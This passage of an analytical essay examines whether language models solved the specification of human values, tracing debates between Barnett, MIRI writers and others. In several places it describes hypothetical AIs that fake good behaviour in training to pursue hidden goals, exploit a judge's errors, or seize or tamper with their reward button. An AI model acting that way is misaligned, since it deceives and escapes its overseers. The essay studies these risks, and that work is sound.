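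This approach depends less on an AI's idea of a perfect world than on how it behaves when it has a chance to do something terrible. Suppose an AI gets a thousand independent opportunities to seize power and rejects each one with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that it rejects them all is only about 37%. Real opportunities wouldn't be independent, and an AI with a settled dislike of seizing power might refuse every time. But a failure could come from a rare lapse that had nothing to do with maximizing a slightly wrong utility function.

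Such lapses are hard to test for. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another of Carlsmith's 2025 essays, identifies the central problem as the lack of a safe and direct test, since developers can't give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world just to see what it does. Carlsmith proposes that they first make sure it follows instructions in situations where a failure would be safe. They would also have to prevent it from faking good behaviour, and he acknowledges that the available methods could easily fail. If they succeeded at both, they could much more easily make sure that the AI also followed instructions in dangerous situations.

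Some of those situations will raise questions that people have never had to answer. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that it matters whether AIs approach such questions as humans would. An AI might agree with people about what counts as harm in every familiar case but apply the idea differently to, say, copies of a person's mind. It could then do something people would consider terrible while sincerely trying to follow an instruction not to harm anyone.

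## Did language models solve the problem of specifying human values?

People can ask a language model whether a plan would do harm, which nobody could do with the Outcome Pump or the enchanted broom. The model usually gives the answer a sensible person would give. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that this was good news about alignment and that MIRI's writers hadn't given it enough weight. He had in mind GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

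### Barnett's argument

The argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* has five steps:

1. Solving value specification means producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
2. MIRI's writers expected this to be hard, quite apart from the difficulty of making an AI care about the results.
3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones, in text, nearly as well as an average person.
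4. It does this openly and on request, so people could use its answers, or those of a later model, as the rating function.
5. Value specification is therefore easier than MIRI's writers expected, and they should be somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

Barnett's claim is about having a rating function for human values, which requires more than an AI that understands those values but less than one that cares about them. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas a rating function gives people an answer whenever they want one. Barnett does not say that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values, and he later added a note at the top of the post to stress this because many replies had assumed he did. He also does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

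One commenter on Barnett's first version of the argument imagined that an AI's concept of human values consisted of 4,000 unlabelled nodes among a model's trillion nodes. The concept would be of little use if nobody could find those nodes. Barnett answered that nobody needs to find them, because people can ask the model about human values in plain English. That is right as long as the model's answers reflect what it has learned about human values. Barnett saw no sign that current models were only pretending.

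Another participant summed up the dispute in terms of information. The complexity of value had seemed to mean that builders would have to get a great many details right. Now a program could contain one short line that calls a language model and asks it what is good. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, the claim is that

K(values) is large, but K(values | language model) is small

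where the second quantity is the length of the shortest program that produces the values when it can also use the language model. Human values are as complex as before, but training has already supplied most of the information. This also bears on the argument by Marklund and colleagues that a safe objective might need an enormous number of bits. A language model could supply many of those bits, though they help only if its ratings are right for the outcomes that a capable agent could reach.

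Barnett suspects that MIRI's writers thought specification was hard partly because they expected machines to master language only just before matching humans at everything else, too late to help. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language ability like GPT-4's so early, but he denies that they ever thought language was a large part of the alignment problem. They could have expected language to come late without believing that.

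The third step is the least secure because Barnett relied on ordinary experience of GPT-4, which mostly gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, rather than on a measured comparison with human judges. He offered to bet that models would soon match people at answering such questions. One commenter expected progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, where being right most of the time proved far easier than avoiding nearly all serious errors.

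In the last step, Barnett asks only for a significant change of opinion. But a problem can look harder overall even as one part of it gets easier. A defender of MIRI replied that it was very bad news that powerful AI had arrived through deep learning, because nobody can read a neural network's reasoning from its weights. The defender added that the good news about language made up for only a little of this.

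### Doing what people mean

A year later, Barnett wrote that he stood by the post but had worded it carelessly. He restated its main idea, saying that many people who worried about AI around 2015 imagined that builders would give a general AI a specific goal, often a utility function written in code, and that the AI would follow it to its logical extreme. An AI asked for as many paperclips as possible, for example, would take the request literally. Barnett considers language models to be general AIs, and they mostly carry out instructions as the user intended. He concluded that the old worry was misguided as a description of these systems.

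Barnett complained that people kept hearing this as a claim about what models understand, when he meant what they do. But this restatement changes the original argument. A model could carry out every ordinary request sensibly without being able to compare two possible futures, as many good employees do. The restatement is therefore a stronger argument against the literal-minded genie, but weaker support for the idea that people now have a function fit for a powerful optimizer. It also involves motivation, since an AI that does what people want must be disposed to do it.

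A commenter asked Barnett who in 2015 had thought it would be hard to build a general AI that follows human values. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed starting with a weak, aligned AI and using it to build stronger ones. Most people who discussed the plan were willing to assume the first step and questioned whether the later ones would work, and Yudkowsky did much the same in 2018. Barnett replied with Bostrom's passage about the programmer who has to define happiness in code. That passage supports him on the difficulty of specification, but it concerns the goal of a future self-improving AI, so it offers little evidence about whether weak systems would follow instructions.

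Barnett also wrote that he didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. Someone who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the example answered that they had used it to show how hard it is to write a simple formal description of an optimizer that fills a cauldron and does nothing else of importance. They had never meant it as a forecast about real machines. Another commenter found this hard to accept, because MIRI had seemed to say repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do simple, limited tasks.

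Language models haven't solved the formal puzzle of writing down a utility function whose maximum is a full cauldron and a dry floor, but they can plan how to fill a cauldron without anyone having written one. The puzzle therefore matters less for systems like GPT-4, though it would matter again if people built a machine to search for whatever a language model rated highest.

### What would count as a solution?

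Barnett considers a rating function adequate if it is "about as good as humans". He thinks demanding more would be unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI's writers had said. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the judgments missing from the wish are ones the wisher would make, so one ordinary brain contains them all. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* also cites Yudkowsky's later explanation that when he called alignment lethally difficult, he meant getting a powerful AI that would not kill literally everyone, not matching human values exactly.

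Soares replied that Barnett was testing the wrong ability. The hard part, he said, had always been to find concepts that would still be worth pursuing when something optimized them very strongly, rather than to know that one should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and her car has a flat tyre. He didn't think that finding such concepts required a superhuman ethicist. He thought that even the best answers to moral dilemmas contain little of what would let people build a wonderful future if they had long enough to work it out.

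Barnett thought this underestimated GPT-4, which seemed to him to grasp many finer points of morality. He said that ordinary humans can presumably find concepts that are worth optimizing for, and that GPT-4 could nearly match them. Soares denied that humans can do this, saying that what they have is "not in the right format for hooking up to a superintelligent optimization process".

MIRI once described the right format as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. No person has such a function. People react to situations they can imagine, and they often change their minds when someone raises a point they missed. Writing down all of someone's present reactions would not settle what they would think of a world unlike any they had considered.

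Barnett then asked whether Soares believed that no humans could meet the standard or that only extraordinary ones could. Barnett was willing to count indirect methods, such as a group of people deliberating for a long time. Soares answered that sufficiently careful humans could meet the standard if indirect methods were allowed and the format requirement was dropped.

The two agreed more here than the tone of the exchange suggests. Soares said that referring the AI to people's own conclusions, as in indirect normativity, was probably the right broad answer to how to describe goodness. If it worked, he didn't think value learning would be all that hard. He said he often explained the fragility of values first because most audiences need to see the problem before they can see why an indirect solution might help.

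They still disagreed about whose conclusions the AI should refer to. Soares warned against using a language model's imitation of a human, since small flaws in how it did philosophy could grow into large differences in what it ended up valuing. An error that grew by 1% with each round of reflection would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand rounds. If each round instead corrected 1% of the error, almost none of it would remain. Soares assumes that reflection would magnify the flaws, which may be true, but how well a model answers everyday moral questions is not good evidence either way.

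Barnett had asked for a prediction of something humans could do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares offered one about the upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Developers would train such a model only on data from before 1990, or on data that excluded everything written by people in his intellectual community, and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect it to come up with an idea like indirect normativity by itself. He acknowledged that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially, and that a model that passed might still be a poor authority on what is good.

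The prediction does not really answer Barnett's request. Almost no one in 1990 would have passed the test, so a model's failure would not show that it was worse than people at judging outcomes. The test measures whether a model can notice an unfamiliar problem and invent a response, which is closer to what Soares cares about than answering dilemmas is. But it would be expensive to run, and both of them could keep their views whatever the result.

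Another defender of MIRI questioned how useful an ordinary standard of judgment could be, since a very short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thinks this solves any part of alignment. People replied that a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks context and can't advise on every decision, while a language model has none of these defects. Barnett later put most weight on this practical advantage. Developers can use a cheap, explicit judge to give feedback throughout training, where they would once have had to rely on much cruder measures of what people want, although answering faster doesn't make the judge more accurate.

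MIRI's defenders didn't all want the same standard. One commenter thought the judge would have to be much better than people, because being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general, and humans have thought very little about how to wield nearly unlimited power well. Barnett asked whether a highly moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world. The commenter thought somebody good and clever enough would not, but wasn't confident about how good and clever that person would need to be.

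Bensinger disagreed that the quality of moral judgment was the main issue. He thought that getting an AI to accept correction would take much less information than making it behave like a trustworthy human, and that this would take far less than giving it ideal values. He would be satisfied with an AI that helped build technology to copy human minds onto computers and then shut itself down. Such an AI might never need to consider a difficult moral question. He still expected it to be very hard to build, partly because there is no safe training data for situations in which a mistake would destroy the world.

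On this view, the concepts worth specifying are ones like "accept correction" and "have little impact", not "good". One participant argued that language models would be little help with these concepts because humans don't live by them, so the training data lacks them. Another replied that people write about them often enough for a model to learn what they mean. The reply is convincing for the ordinary meanings of the words, but it is less clear that the writing settles what counts as a small impact when an AI does something nobody has done before.

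### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter suggested that people in the discussion were using "human values" in two ways. Barnett and most commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI's writers meant what people would value after an idealized process of reflection. Yudkowsky calls the result of such a process coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

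You can find out what people say they value by asking GPT-4 or a passer-by. Finding out what they would value after ideal reflection would require working through moral arguments and inventing new concepts. The commenter thought this was about as hard as making scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4. Models have since become much better at original research, so the comparison is less discouraging than it was in 2023. But people have no agreed way to check a new moral idea, whereas they can check a proof or repeat an experiment.

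A passage Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 supports the commenter's reading. He says that no set of training examples could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good", because humans haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain and would have to settle them by argument. This is good evidence that MIRI's defenders did not invent its higher standard as an excuse after language models appeared. It does not show that they always made the standard clear, and a reader of the story about the burning building could easily have missed it.

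The commenter was not sure that the idea of values after ideal reflection is coherent. Grace suggested that people's conclusions may depend on how the reflection goes. If so, there would be no single correct function for an AI to learn, and failing to learn it could hardly be the reason to expect a catastrophe.

Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky's full ambition required idealized values, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised against attempting this at first. Yudkowsky wanted people to begin with a task AI, which would carry out limited jobs for its users. He thought specifying a single job safely might be easier than specifying everything of value. For a job such as curing cancer, he divided the problem into three parts. The AI has to recognize outcomes in which it has done the job, find a plan that reaches one without bad side effects, and let the user confirm that the plan is acceptable.

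In Barnett's view, GPT-4 made progress on all three for everyday jobs. It could usually tell what the user wanted, avoid absurd methods and point out ambiguities in the request. Confirmation is probably the weakest of the three. A user can check a plan for a birthday party by reading it, but a plan for curing cancer might contain steps that no human understands, and the user would then depend on the AI's explanation of them.

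The commenter who had raised the problem of unlabelled nodes drew a similar distinction, agreeing with Barnett that GPT-4 judged outcomes well in familiar situations but doubting that it would reach the conclusions of ideal reflection about what kind of utopia to build. Barnett thought this moved the goalposts, since hardly any humans could describe a utopia either. He added that an AI with common-sense morality would not rush to build one, but would avoid drastic and irreversible actions and work out with people what sort of future they wanted.

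That answer is persuasive for an AI that acts on common-sense morality, but it doesn't cover an AI that uses somebody else's common-sense morality as a score. If a judge rates caution and consultation highly, an optimizer will look for whatever the judge rates as most cautious and consultative, which may differ from what actually is.

### A judge under pressure

People who say that a language model has "specified" human values may have quite different systems in mind. In *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Byrnes describes one in which the language model rates plans and a separate planner produces plans that optimize those ratings. Argmax matters most in this system because the planner does not share the language model's understanding of what the ratings are for.

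Suppose that a judge is right about every plan except one in 10,000, and that it rates these rare plans above all others when they would in fact be disastrous. A developer who tested it on 1,000 plans chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If a planner generates n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest rating, the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

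| Plans the planner considers | Chance that it carries out a disastrous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. It would be a good adviser to someone choosing among a handful of plans, but a terrible objective for a planner that considered 100,000. A human judge who made the same errors would do no better. People get by with imperfect moral judgment partly because nobody searches through 100,000 plans for the one that would fool them most. So a model that matches human judgment may be good enough only for the amount of optimization that human judgment normally faces.

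A more accurate judge would help. If it overrated one plan in a million, the planner could consider 10,000 plans at about a 1% risk. Requiring two judges to agree would also help if their mistakes were independent. If each overrated one plan in 10,000, both would overrate the same plan once in 100 million. But two language models that learned from similar text would probably share some of their mistakes. If they shared a tenth of them, both would overrate about one plan in 100,000.

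This calculation assumes that the planner draws its plans at random. A planner that learned which features raised the rating could find the judge's mistakes much faster. But the worst mistakes may not be disasters, and a judge as cautious as the pessimistic reward models of 2025 would be much harder to exploit.

Experiments on overoptimization give some idea of how model judges behave under optimization pressure. But Gao and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues, treated a large model's judgments as the truth, so their results show how an imitation of that model fails. They can't show how the large model's own judgments would differ from people's if something optimized directly against them, which is an important part of the problem.

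Barnett's proposal would relieve one constraint in those experiments, the shortage of human comparisons, because a language model can supply as many comparisons as developers want. But extra comparisons raise the achievable gain only slowly, and if a model supplies them, the gain is in what that model approves of. Where the model's judgment differs from people's, training on more of its comparisons would reproduce the difference more precisely.

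In a discussion with Byrnes about unreliable AIs, the researcher Abram Demski described why such failures are hard to anticipate. He imagined an AI's abilities as a landscape, where some training methods produce a gentle slope from easy tasks to hard ones and others produce a cliff. An AI near a cliff does very well at everything people can easily test, so they assume it will also do well on tasks just beyond those. Byrnes thought that an AI with this defect was simply a weak AI, and that AIs would have to extrapolate better before they could become superintelligent anyway. If he is right, moral judgment may improve along with other abilities, but this would not by itself stop a planner from looking for cases where that judgment fails.

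A language model acting as a judge also has to rely on a description of the outcome, which a capable planner might influence. One participant suggested that an AI told to rescue someone's mother might instead simulate a reassuring phone call from her. Even a judge with good values would rate the rescue highly if it heard the call, because its information would be false. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly argued that a slightly misaligned AI might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous in a robot's body, because acting in the physical world offers many more ways to exploit the difference between its values and people's.

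Even a perfect judge would have trouble rating single actions. Byrnes considered an oracle that could tell an AI how good each action was by the standard of ideal human preferences. Beginning a sentence with the word "The" could be good or bad, depending on what the AI will say next. So using ratings of outcomes to guide behaviour also requires predicting what the AI will do later, and errors in that prediction can lead to an action being misrated even when the outcomes are rated correctly.

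The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether he was proposing to use a language model's answers as the reward for training a more agentic AI. Barnett said this was basically his proposal for AI of roughly human ability, though a real plan would involve much more engineering. He gave it a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction. The plan assumes there is also a way to make the AI's goals carry over to new situations.

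Kokotajlo then distinguished three goals the trained AI might have. It might want outcomes the judge actually rates highly, outcomes the judge would rate highly if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that are good. Barnett thought he meant the second. Kokotajlo objected that such an AI would still exploit mistakes the judge makes without any tampering. If it found harmful text that an untampered judge would wrongly rate very highly, it would have reason to produce that text, even after training had ended. It would be like Turner's evaluation-child, who wants his mother's approval and so treats a flaw in her judgment as an opportunity.

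Barnett accepted much of this for superintelligence. He wrote that people would still need better ways to supervise AIs more capable than themselves, partly because optimizing a human-level specification to the extreme might expose strange errors in it. He hoped millions of aligned, human-level AIs would help find them. His claim that specification has become easier is therefore strongest for machines that don't search very hard for a high rating, or that use their understanding of human values to choose what to do rather than as a score to maximize.

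A language model that carries out a request itself, without a separate planner, seems closer to the second kind. Its knowledge of what people want shapes the plans it generates, so it may never produce the bizarre ones that a judge would misrate. But developers also train such models by rewarding highly rated behaviour, and this training is itself a search. If the judge is a model, each round of training can favour whatever behaviour the judge overrates, even if the finished model never compares two plans.

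## Was the worry always about motivation?

MIRI's defenders mostly accepted that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones, but they replied to Barnett that the classic argument was about what an AI wants. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he had not at any time since 1996 expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict which answers people would approve of. In his view, it is straightforward in theory to give a machine accurate beliefs but not to shape its preferences, and MIRI's warnings had always been about preferences.

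### A shape in the preferences

If the worry was always about motivation, why did MIRI's writers talk so much about the complexity of value? Yudkowsky's answer is that builders have to get a particular pattern, which he calls a shape, into the AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The more detail the pattern contains, the more can go wrong in that step, even if the AI knows the pattern perfectly well.

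Suppose a training method has a 99% chance of getting each detail of human values into an AI's preferences, independently of the others. Its chance of getting every detail in would be 99% for one detail, 37% for a hundred, and 0.004% for a thousand. These figures would be the same however well the AI understood the details, but they depend on the assumption of independence. If an AI could acquire all the details at once, by coming to want whatever certain people want, the training method would have only one thing to get right instead of a thousand.

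Yudkowsky accepted that an AI must represent human values before it can be motivated by them. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine if anyone could build it, but are no reason for hope. However, physics rules out perpetual motion, while no known law prevents people from giving an AI particular preferences. The comparison shows how hard Yudkowsky thinks the problem is, but it gives no reason to agree with him.

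Barnett thought Yudkowsky had answered a claim Barnett never made, that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand people. In October 2024 comments under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Barnett explained how his point bears on motivation. If people have a usable function that rates states of the world, the AI only has to care about that function, and a reference to it is short however complicated human values are.

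Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as something physical, such as a person pressing a button. An AI that experimented to find out what controls the button would discover that it could drug the person, or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control. He argued that judging work is usually easier than doing it, and that people can check the work with the help of tools that have no goals of their own.

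Yudkowsky's example assumes that the AI ends up wanting whatever makes the button go down. Turner's comparison of training to a chisel gives a reason to doubt this, since what rewards a learner need not become its goal. But the same doubt applies to Barnett's proposal, which needs the AI to care about what the function's ratings are supposed to mean. A short reference to the function makes the target easier to describe, but it doesn't settle what the AI will want.

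Soares's value learning paper contains an older example of how an AI can lose its goal as its beliefs improve. Programmers want an AI to make diamonds, so they write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world. The AI then learns nuclear physics, and its new model is made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool no longer finds any carbon, so the AI is indifferent between nearly all outcomes, and its choices depend on the tiny probability it still gives to atoms being fundamental. A hand-written tool is especially brittle, however, and a network that learned a flexible concept of carbon might keep it through such a change, as chemists did.

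### Does reality bite back?

Bensinger argued that training should produce true beliefs more easily than good preferences, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A fault in reasoning that makes an AI bad at biochemistry will probably make it bad at economics too, so practice at almost any demanding task tends to correct the fault. But an AI can care less about human welfare without being any worse at astrophysics, so such practice need not correct its preferences.

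In his example, programmers want an AI to be good at many things, including Atari games, and to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Practice at some Atari games improves its play at others, but doesn't make it care more about diamonds. Suppose training happens to produce an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi. This AI works out that its programmers want diamonds, and concludes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get what it wants. In training it behaves exactly like an AI that loves diamonds, so training doesn't select against it.

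A pseudonymous commenter, 1a3orn, replied that which errors training penalizes depends on what developers choose to reward. If half of the examples in training and testing reward an AI for doing the right thing, then wrong preferences reduce its reward as much as false beliefs do. The corrections also get finer as training goes on. For example, an AI that had learned never to lie, even to Nazis, would lose reward in cases where that exception matters. 1a3orn also objected to the idea that there is a general pull towards capability but none towards good motives, because developers control what training reinforces and can make it as morally sensitive as they like.

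This is a good answer for wrong preferences that lead to wrong behaviour during training, but not for the AI that wants digits of pi, which behaves perfectly. However, that AI has to do more than one that simply wants diamonds, because on every task it must recall what its programmers want and infer that it should go along with them. If the inference failed once in a thousand tasks, a million tasks would give training about a thousand chances to penalize it. On the other hand, the extra work might be very small for an AI that already understands its programmers well. So Bensinger's example shows that training can leave a wrong goal in place, but not that training is likely to produce one.

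The order in which an AI gains understanding and abilities also matters. An AI can't use good behaviour as a strategy until it understands that it is in training. One participant in the October 2024 discussion suggested that a key question is whether an AI understands human values while it is still too weak to escape people's control. Language models came to understand a great deal about human values while they were still that weak. Developers therefore had a chance to train on those concepts early, which they wouldn't have had if AIs had understood human values only once they were superintelligent.

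### A short pointer to a complicated thing

Another participant argued that Barnett had misidentified the role of complexity. In Barnett's reading, complex values are a problem because they are hard to refer to, and a language model solves that problem. The participant thought the problem was that people don't know how to steer the process that gives an AI its values, and that without steering, this process is much less likely to produce a complicated goal than a simple one.

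The participant illustrated this with Alice, who wants to grow meat from cow cells in vats and needs cells with about 500 particular genetic variants. Bob gives her a computer program that identifies the right variants, and says the target is no longer complex because one line of code can refer to it. Alice replies that her cells are not drawn from a list of computer programs. She still has no way to put the variants into them, and having the program on her computer won't make them mutate towards the right ones.

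If builders had no control over an AI's goal, the complexity of the goal they wanted would hardly matter. A random draw would almost never produce a goal chosen in advance, even a fairly simple one. A goal that takes 20 bits to specify would come up about once in a million draws. Complexity matters most when builders have some control but not enough. If they could reliably set 1,000 bits and the rest were random, they would always get a 1,000-bit goal but would get a 1,020-bit goal only about once in a million attempts.

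Facts about human values can't settle how much control builders have, because that depends on training methods. Another participant objected that Alice's situation is the one Yudkowsky faced in 2007, when nobody had any idea how to use a machine's own concepts to direct it. Researchers have since proposed several ways to do that. The proposals may fail, but the complexity of human values is not enough to show that they do.

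Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave the most precise account of what has changed. He thinks the relevant quantity is a goal's complexity given everything in the AI's model of the world. If the model already represents people and what they want, a short pointer may be enough to pick out the intended goal. But a better model also makes it easier to point to other goals. If training favours simple goals that fit the data, what counts is how long the pointer to the intended goal is compared with the pointers to its rivals:

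odds of the intended goal against a rival = 2^(rival's length − intended goal's length)

Suppose the intended goal needs a 40-bit pointer and a rival needs 35 bits. The rival is then 32 times as likely. If a better world model shortens both pointers by 20 bits, the rival is still 32 times as likely. If it shortens the intended goal's pointer by 20 bits and the rival's by only 10, the intended goal becomes 32 times as likely as the rival. Because language models understand human values, we know that the intended goal's pointer has become shorter, but to compare the two goals we also need to know how much the rival's pointer has shortened.

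Hubinger's main concern is that the intended goal has many rivals. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later. A thousand such goals, each 5 bits longer than the intended one, would together be about 31 times as likely as the intended one. The success of language models did suggest to him that the goal of simply predicting text may be easy to point to, perhaps easier than human values, but he thought it was unclear whether it was also easier than a deceptive goal.

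One objection is that an AI could just phone a stranger and ask what is good. The instruction to make the call is short, but that doesn't make the AI care about the answer. One reply was that a language model inside an AI is less like a stranger than like someone equally clever who is plugged into your brain and follows your whole train of thought. On the older picture, builders would assemble an AI from parts unrelated to human values, and the AI would work out those values only after it was built. Now the parts contain the concepts from the beginning, so builders have something to point at. The person who made this reply admitted that properly pointing at a concept inside a network was still hard. The disagreement about motivation therefore remains, though builders have more to start with.

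### Do models only predict what people value?

Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences is clear for an imagined superintelligence, but Turner asked how anyone could apply it to GPT-4. He often heard people dismiss work on existing models by claiming that developers weren't getting those models to care about anything, and he asked what evidence about a model's inner workings could support that claim.

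Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a score that comes from information theory. Turner thought this didn't show that the finished model is only a predictor, because the mathematics of a training score is weak evidence about the internal structure of the model it produces. He saw no basis for confidence that a model merely predicts the completion of a task and doesn't in some sense want to complete it. He argued that if developers can change how a model behaves, that is real evidence that they can change its motives.

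A commenter defended the word "predictor" on the grounds that a model outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, and programmers decide how to use those probabilities. In this sense, the word doesn't explain why a model assigns the probabilities it does, so it can't support the claim that models have no preferences. The commenter also doubted that models have preferences because GPT-4 worked so differently from a human brain that it probably had nothing like human wanting. That may be true, but a chess program has nothing like human wanting either, and it still steers every game towards a win. An AI whose behaviour reliably serves some end can be safe or dangerous whether or not it works like a human brain.

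Vojta Kovarik, who endorses much of MIRI's view, conceded that existing models do care about people's preferences, but wrote that the problem was always to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. Such an AI wouldn't also care about other things, such as accurate prediction. Its concern for people's preferences would generalize correctly instead of becoming a desire for approval, and would persist even if the AI optimized much harder. This is a stronger defence than the claim that models only predict, because it is compatible with everything people see models do. It also differs from the claim that nobody can get an AI to care about anything.

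### What the early record supports

Whether MIRI's argument changed is a separate question from whether the present argument is right. The defenders are correct, and Barnett agrees, that the early texts describe superintelligences that understand people but aren't motivated by what they understand.

Bensinger also corrected a piece of Barnett's evidence. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* cites Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be hard, as evidence that MIRI expected difficulty producing a function for human values. In context, Soares was discussing how to find the part of an AI's world model that represents a person's preferences, and how to keep track of it when the AI switches from modeling the person as a simple agent to modeling cells and atoms. Bensinger reads this as a problem of connecting those preferences to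 the AI's goals. On that reading, the remark describes the same kind of problem as the example of the diamond AI that lost its goal when it learned nuclear physics.

Other passages support Barnett. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the pages on AI, says that complexity of value should make a nice AI hard to build because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Another Arbital page says that having a function for the true value of any possible universe would probably solve "the whole problem". Both pages seem to treat specification as a major part of the problem.

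Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* records that in 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark came with a comparison to chess, where programs went from playing a legal game to beating grandmasters in only a few decades. It is about how quickly one ability would follow the other, not about which part of alignment is difficult.

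Bensinger says that in 2014 MIRI reluctantly adopted "value specification" as its name for the problem that would remain once people could make an AI reliably maximize something like diamonds. MIRI's researchers thought of this remaining problem as smallish but not trivial. Soares has likewise said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. These accounts may well describe what the researchers believed, but the published stories would have given readers a different impression, because in most of them the machine faithfully pursues the wrong objective. Bensinger later said that MIRI should have been more explicit about the difficulty of getting a chosen goal into an AI. He also said that parts of the genie essay he wrote before working at MIRI now seemed false or confusing, including its assumption that people could give a powerful AI a hand-written utility function.

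Both problems were present from early on, but the emphasis moved from one to the other. In the early stories, disaster typically comes from an AI that acquires the goal its builders wrote, whereas in the 2023 defence it comes from an AI that never acquires the goal they intended. GPT-4 is evidence mainly about the first kind of failure. The claim that the worry was *always* about motivation is accurate for one part of the early work but misleading about the whole.

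None of this shows how hard it is to give an AI the right motivations. Barnett wrote in the original post that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than any mistakes it made ten years ago. A commenter disagreed, saying that people who have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction should get less attention until they explain what went wrong. That is a fair reason to examine the new argument closely, but not to reject it.

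### Looking back in 2024

In 2024, Barnett's post came up in LessWrong's annual review of older posts. By then Barnett thought it had been a mistake to reply to MIRI in MIRI's own terms. Seth Herd, another participant, called the post "important but not well executed". Herd thought the most important question available might be why some researchers think alignment is very difficult and others think it is fairly easy, and that the discussion had failed to make progress on it.

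One reviewer argued that nearly everybody in the community had changed their mind between 2007 and 2023. In 2007 they thought nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and by 2023 a language model had done it. The reviewer accused MIRI's defenders of forgetting this, and found it implausible that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* was not a parable about AI. The reviewer added that someone who read the old essays in 2024 would know their contents better than someone relying on memories from 2008. Martin Randall also thought the change of mind was real, but pointed out that it affected little of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster has 43 items, and Randall thought Barnett's post dealt with part of one.

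The October 2024 exchange resolved some of the disagreement. Yudkowsky said that his 2007 story illustrates how simple physical conditions fail to capture what people want. He objected to Barnett describing it with the later term "outer alignment", which means getting the stated objective right. Barnett answered that he had never disputed the story, only the larger argument in which people had used it. Another participant read the exchange the same way. A third suggested that Yudkowsky had seen so many bad arguments that he was too quick to mistake new ones for them. Yudkowsky replied that whichever arguments he chose to answer, somebody would say they weren't the real ones, so he would like a system in which people paid to nominate the ones he ought to answer.

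### Missing the target and the harm it does

The first premise of the motivation version of the argument is that training will probably leave an AI with preferences other than the intended ones. The second is that an AI with those preferences will do terrible harm. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Hubinger's points about shapes, rewards and pointers support the first premise, and none of them requires a maximizer. For example, a dog trained not to steal food may have learned only not to steal while its owner is in the room.

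The second premise depends on how large the miss is and on how hard the AI pursues what it wants. In a near miss, the AI's preferences agree with people's in all ordinary situations. Bensinger thinks that even goals far more complicated than the smiles in Yudkowsky's fable tend to break down when an AI optimizes very hard. Kovarik's condition that an AI's concern must survive more optimization implies the same. So the motivation version still needs strong optimization to turn a near miss into a catastrophe, although it doesn't need an explicit utility function or an exhaustive search.

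An AI whose values are far from human values, such as one that wants only digits of pi or only paperclips, can be dangerous without extreme optimization. The danger depends on whether the AI can take resources from people and how many it wants.

To illustrate how the premises combine, suppose training gives an AI exactly the intended preferences 10% of the time, preferences close to the intended ones 80%, and preferences far from them 10%.

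| How the AI pursues its preferences | Chance of disaster after a near miss | Chance of disaster after a wide miss | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely hard | 90% | 95% | 81.5% |
| Mildly | 5% | 50% | 9% |

Training is equally unreliable in both rows. Most of the risk in the top row comes from near misses, and most of that risk disappears in the bottom row, where the AI optimizes mildly. Wide misses account for more than half of the risk that remains. Someone who expects mostly wide misses therefore relies much less on the assumption that the AI is a maximizer than someone who expects training to get human values nearly right.

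One commenter on Barnett's post asked why becoming more intelligent would make an AI drop most of its values and push a few of them to a deadly extreme. People value variety and dislike extremes, and an AI that had learned human values would have learned that too. A defender of the worry can answer that the AI may know about this dislike without sharing it. But an AI with none of people's moderation would lack a large part of human values, so this answer assumes a wider gap between the AI's values and ours, and it needs its own evidence that training would produce that gap.

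### The 2025 book

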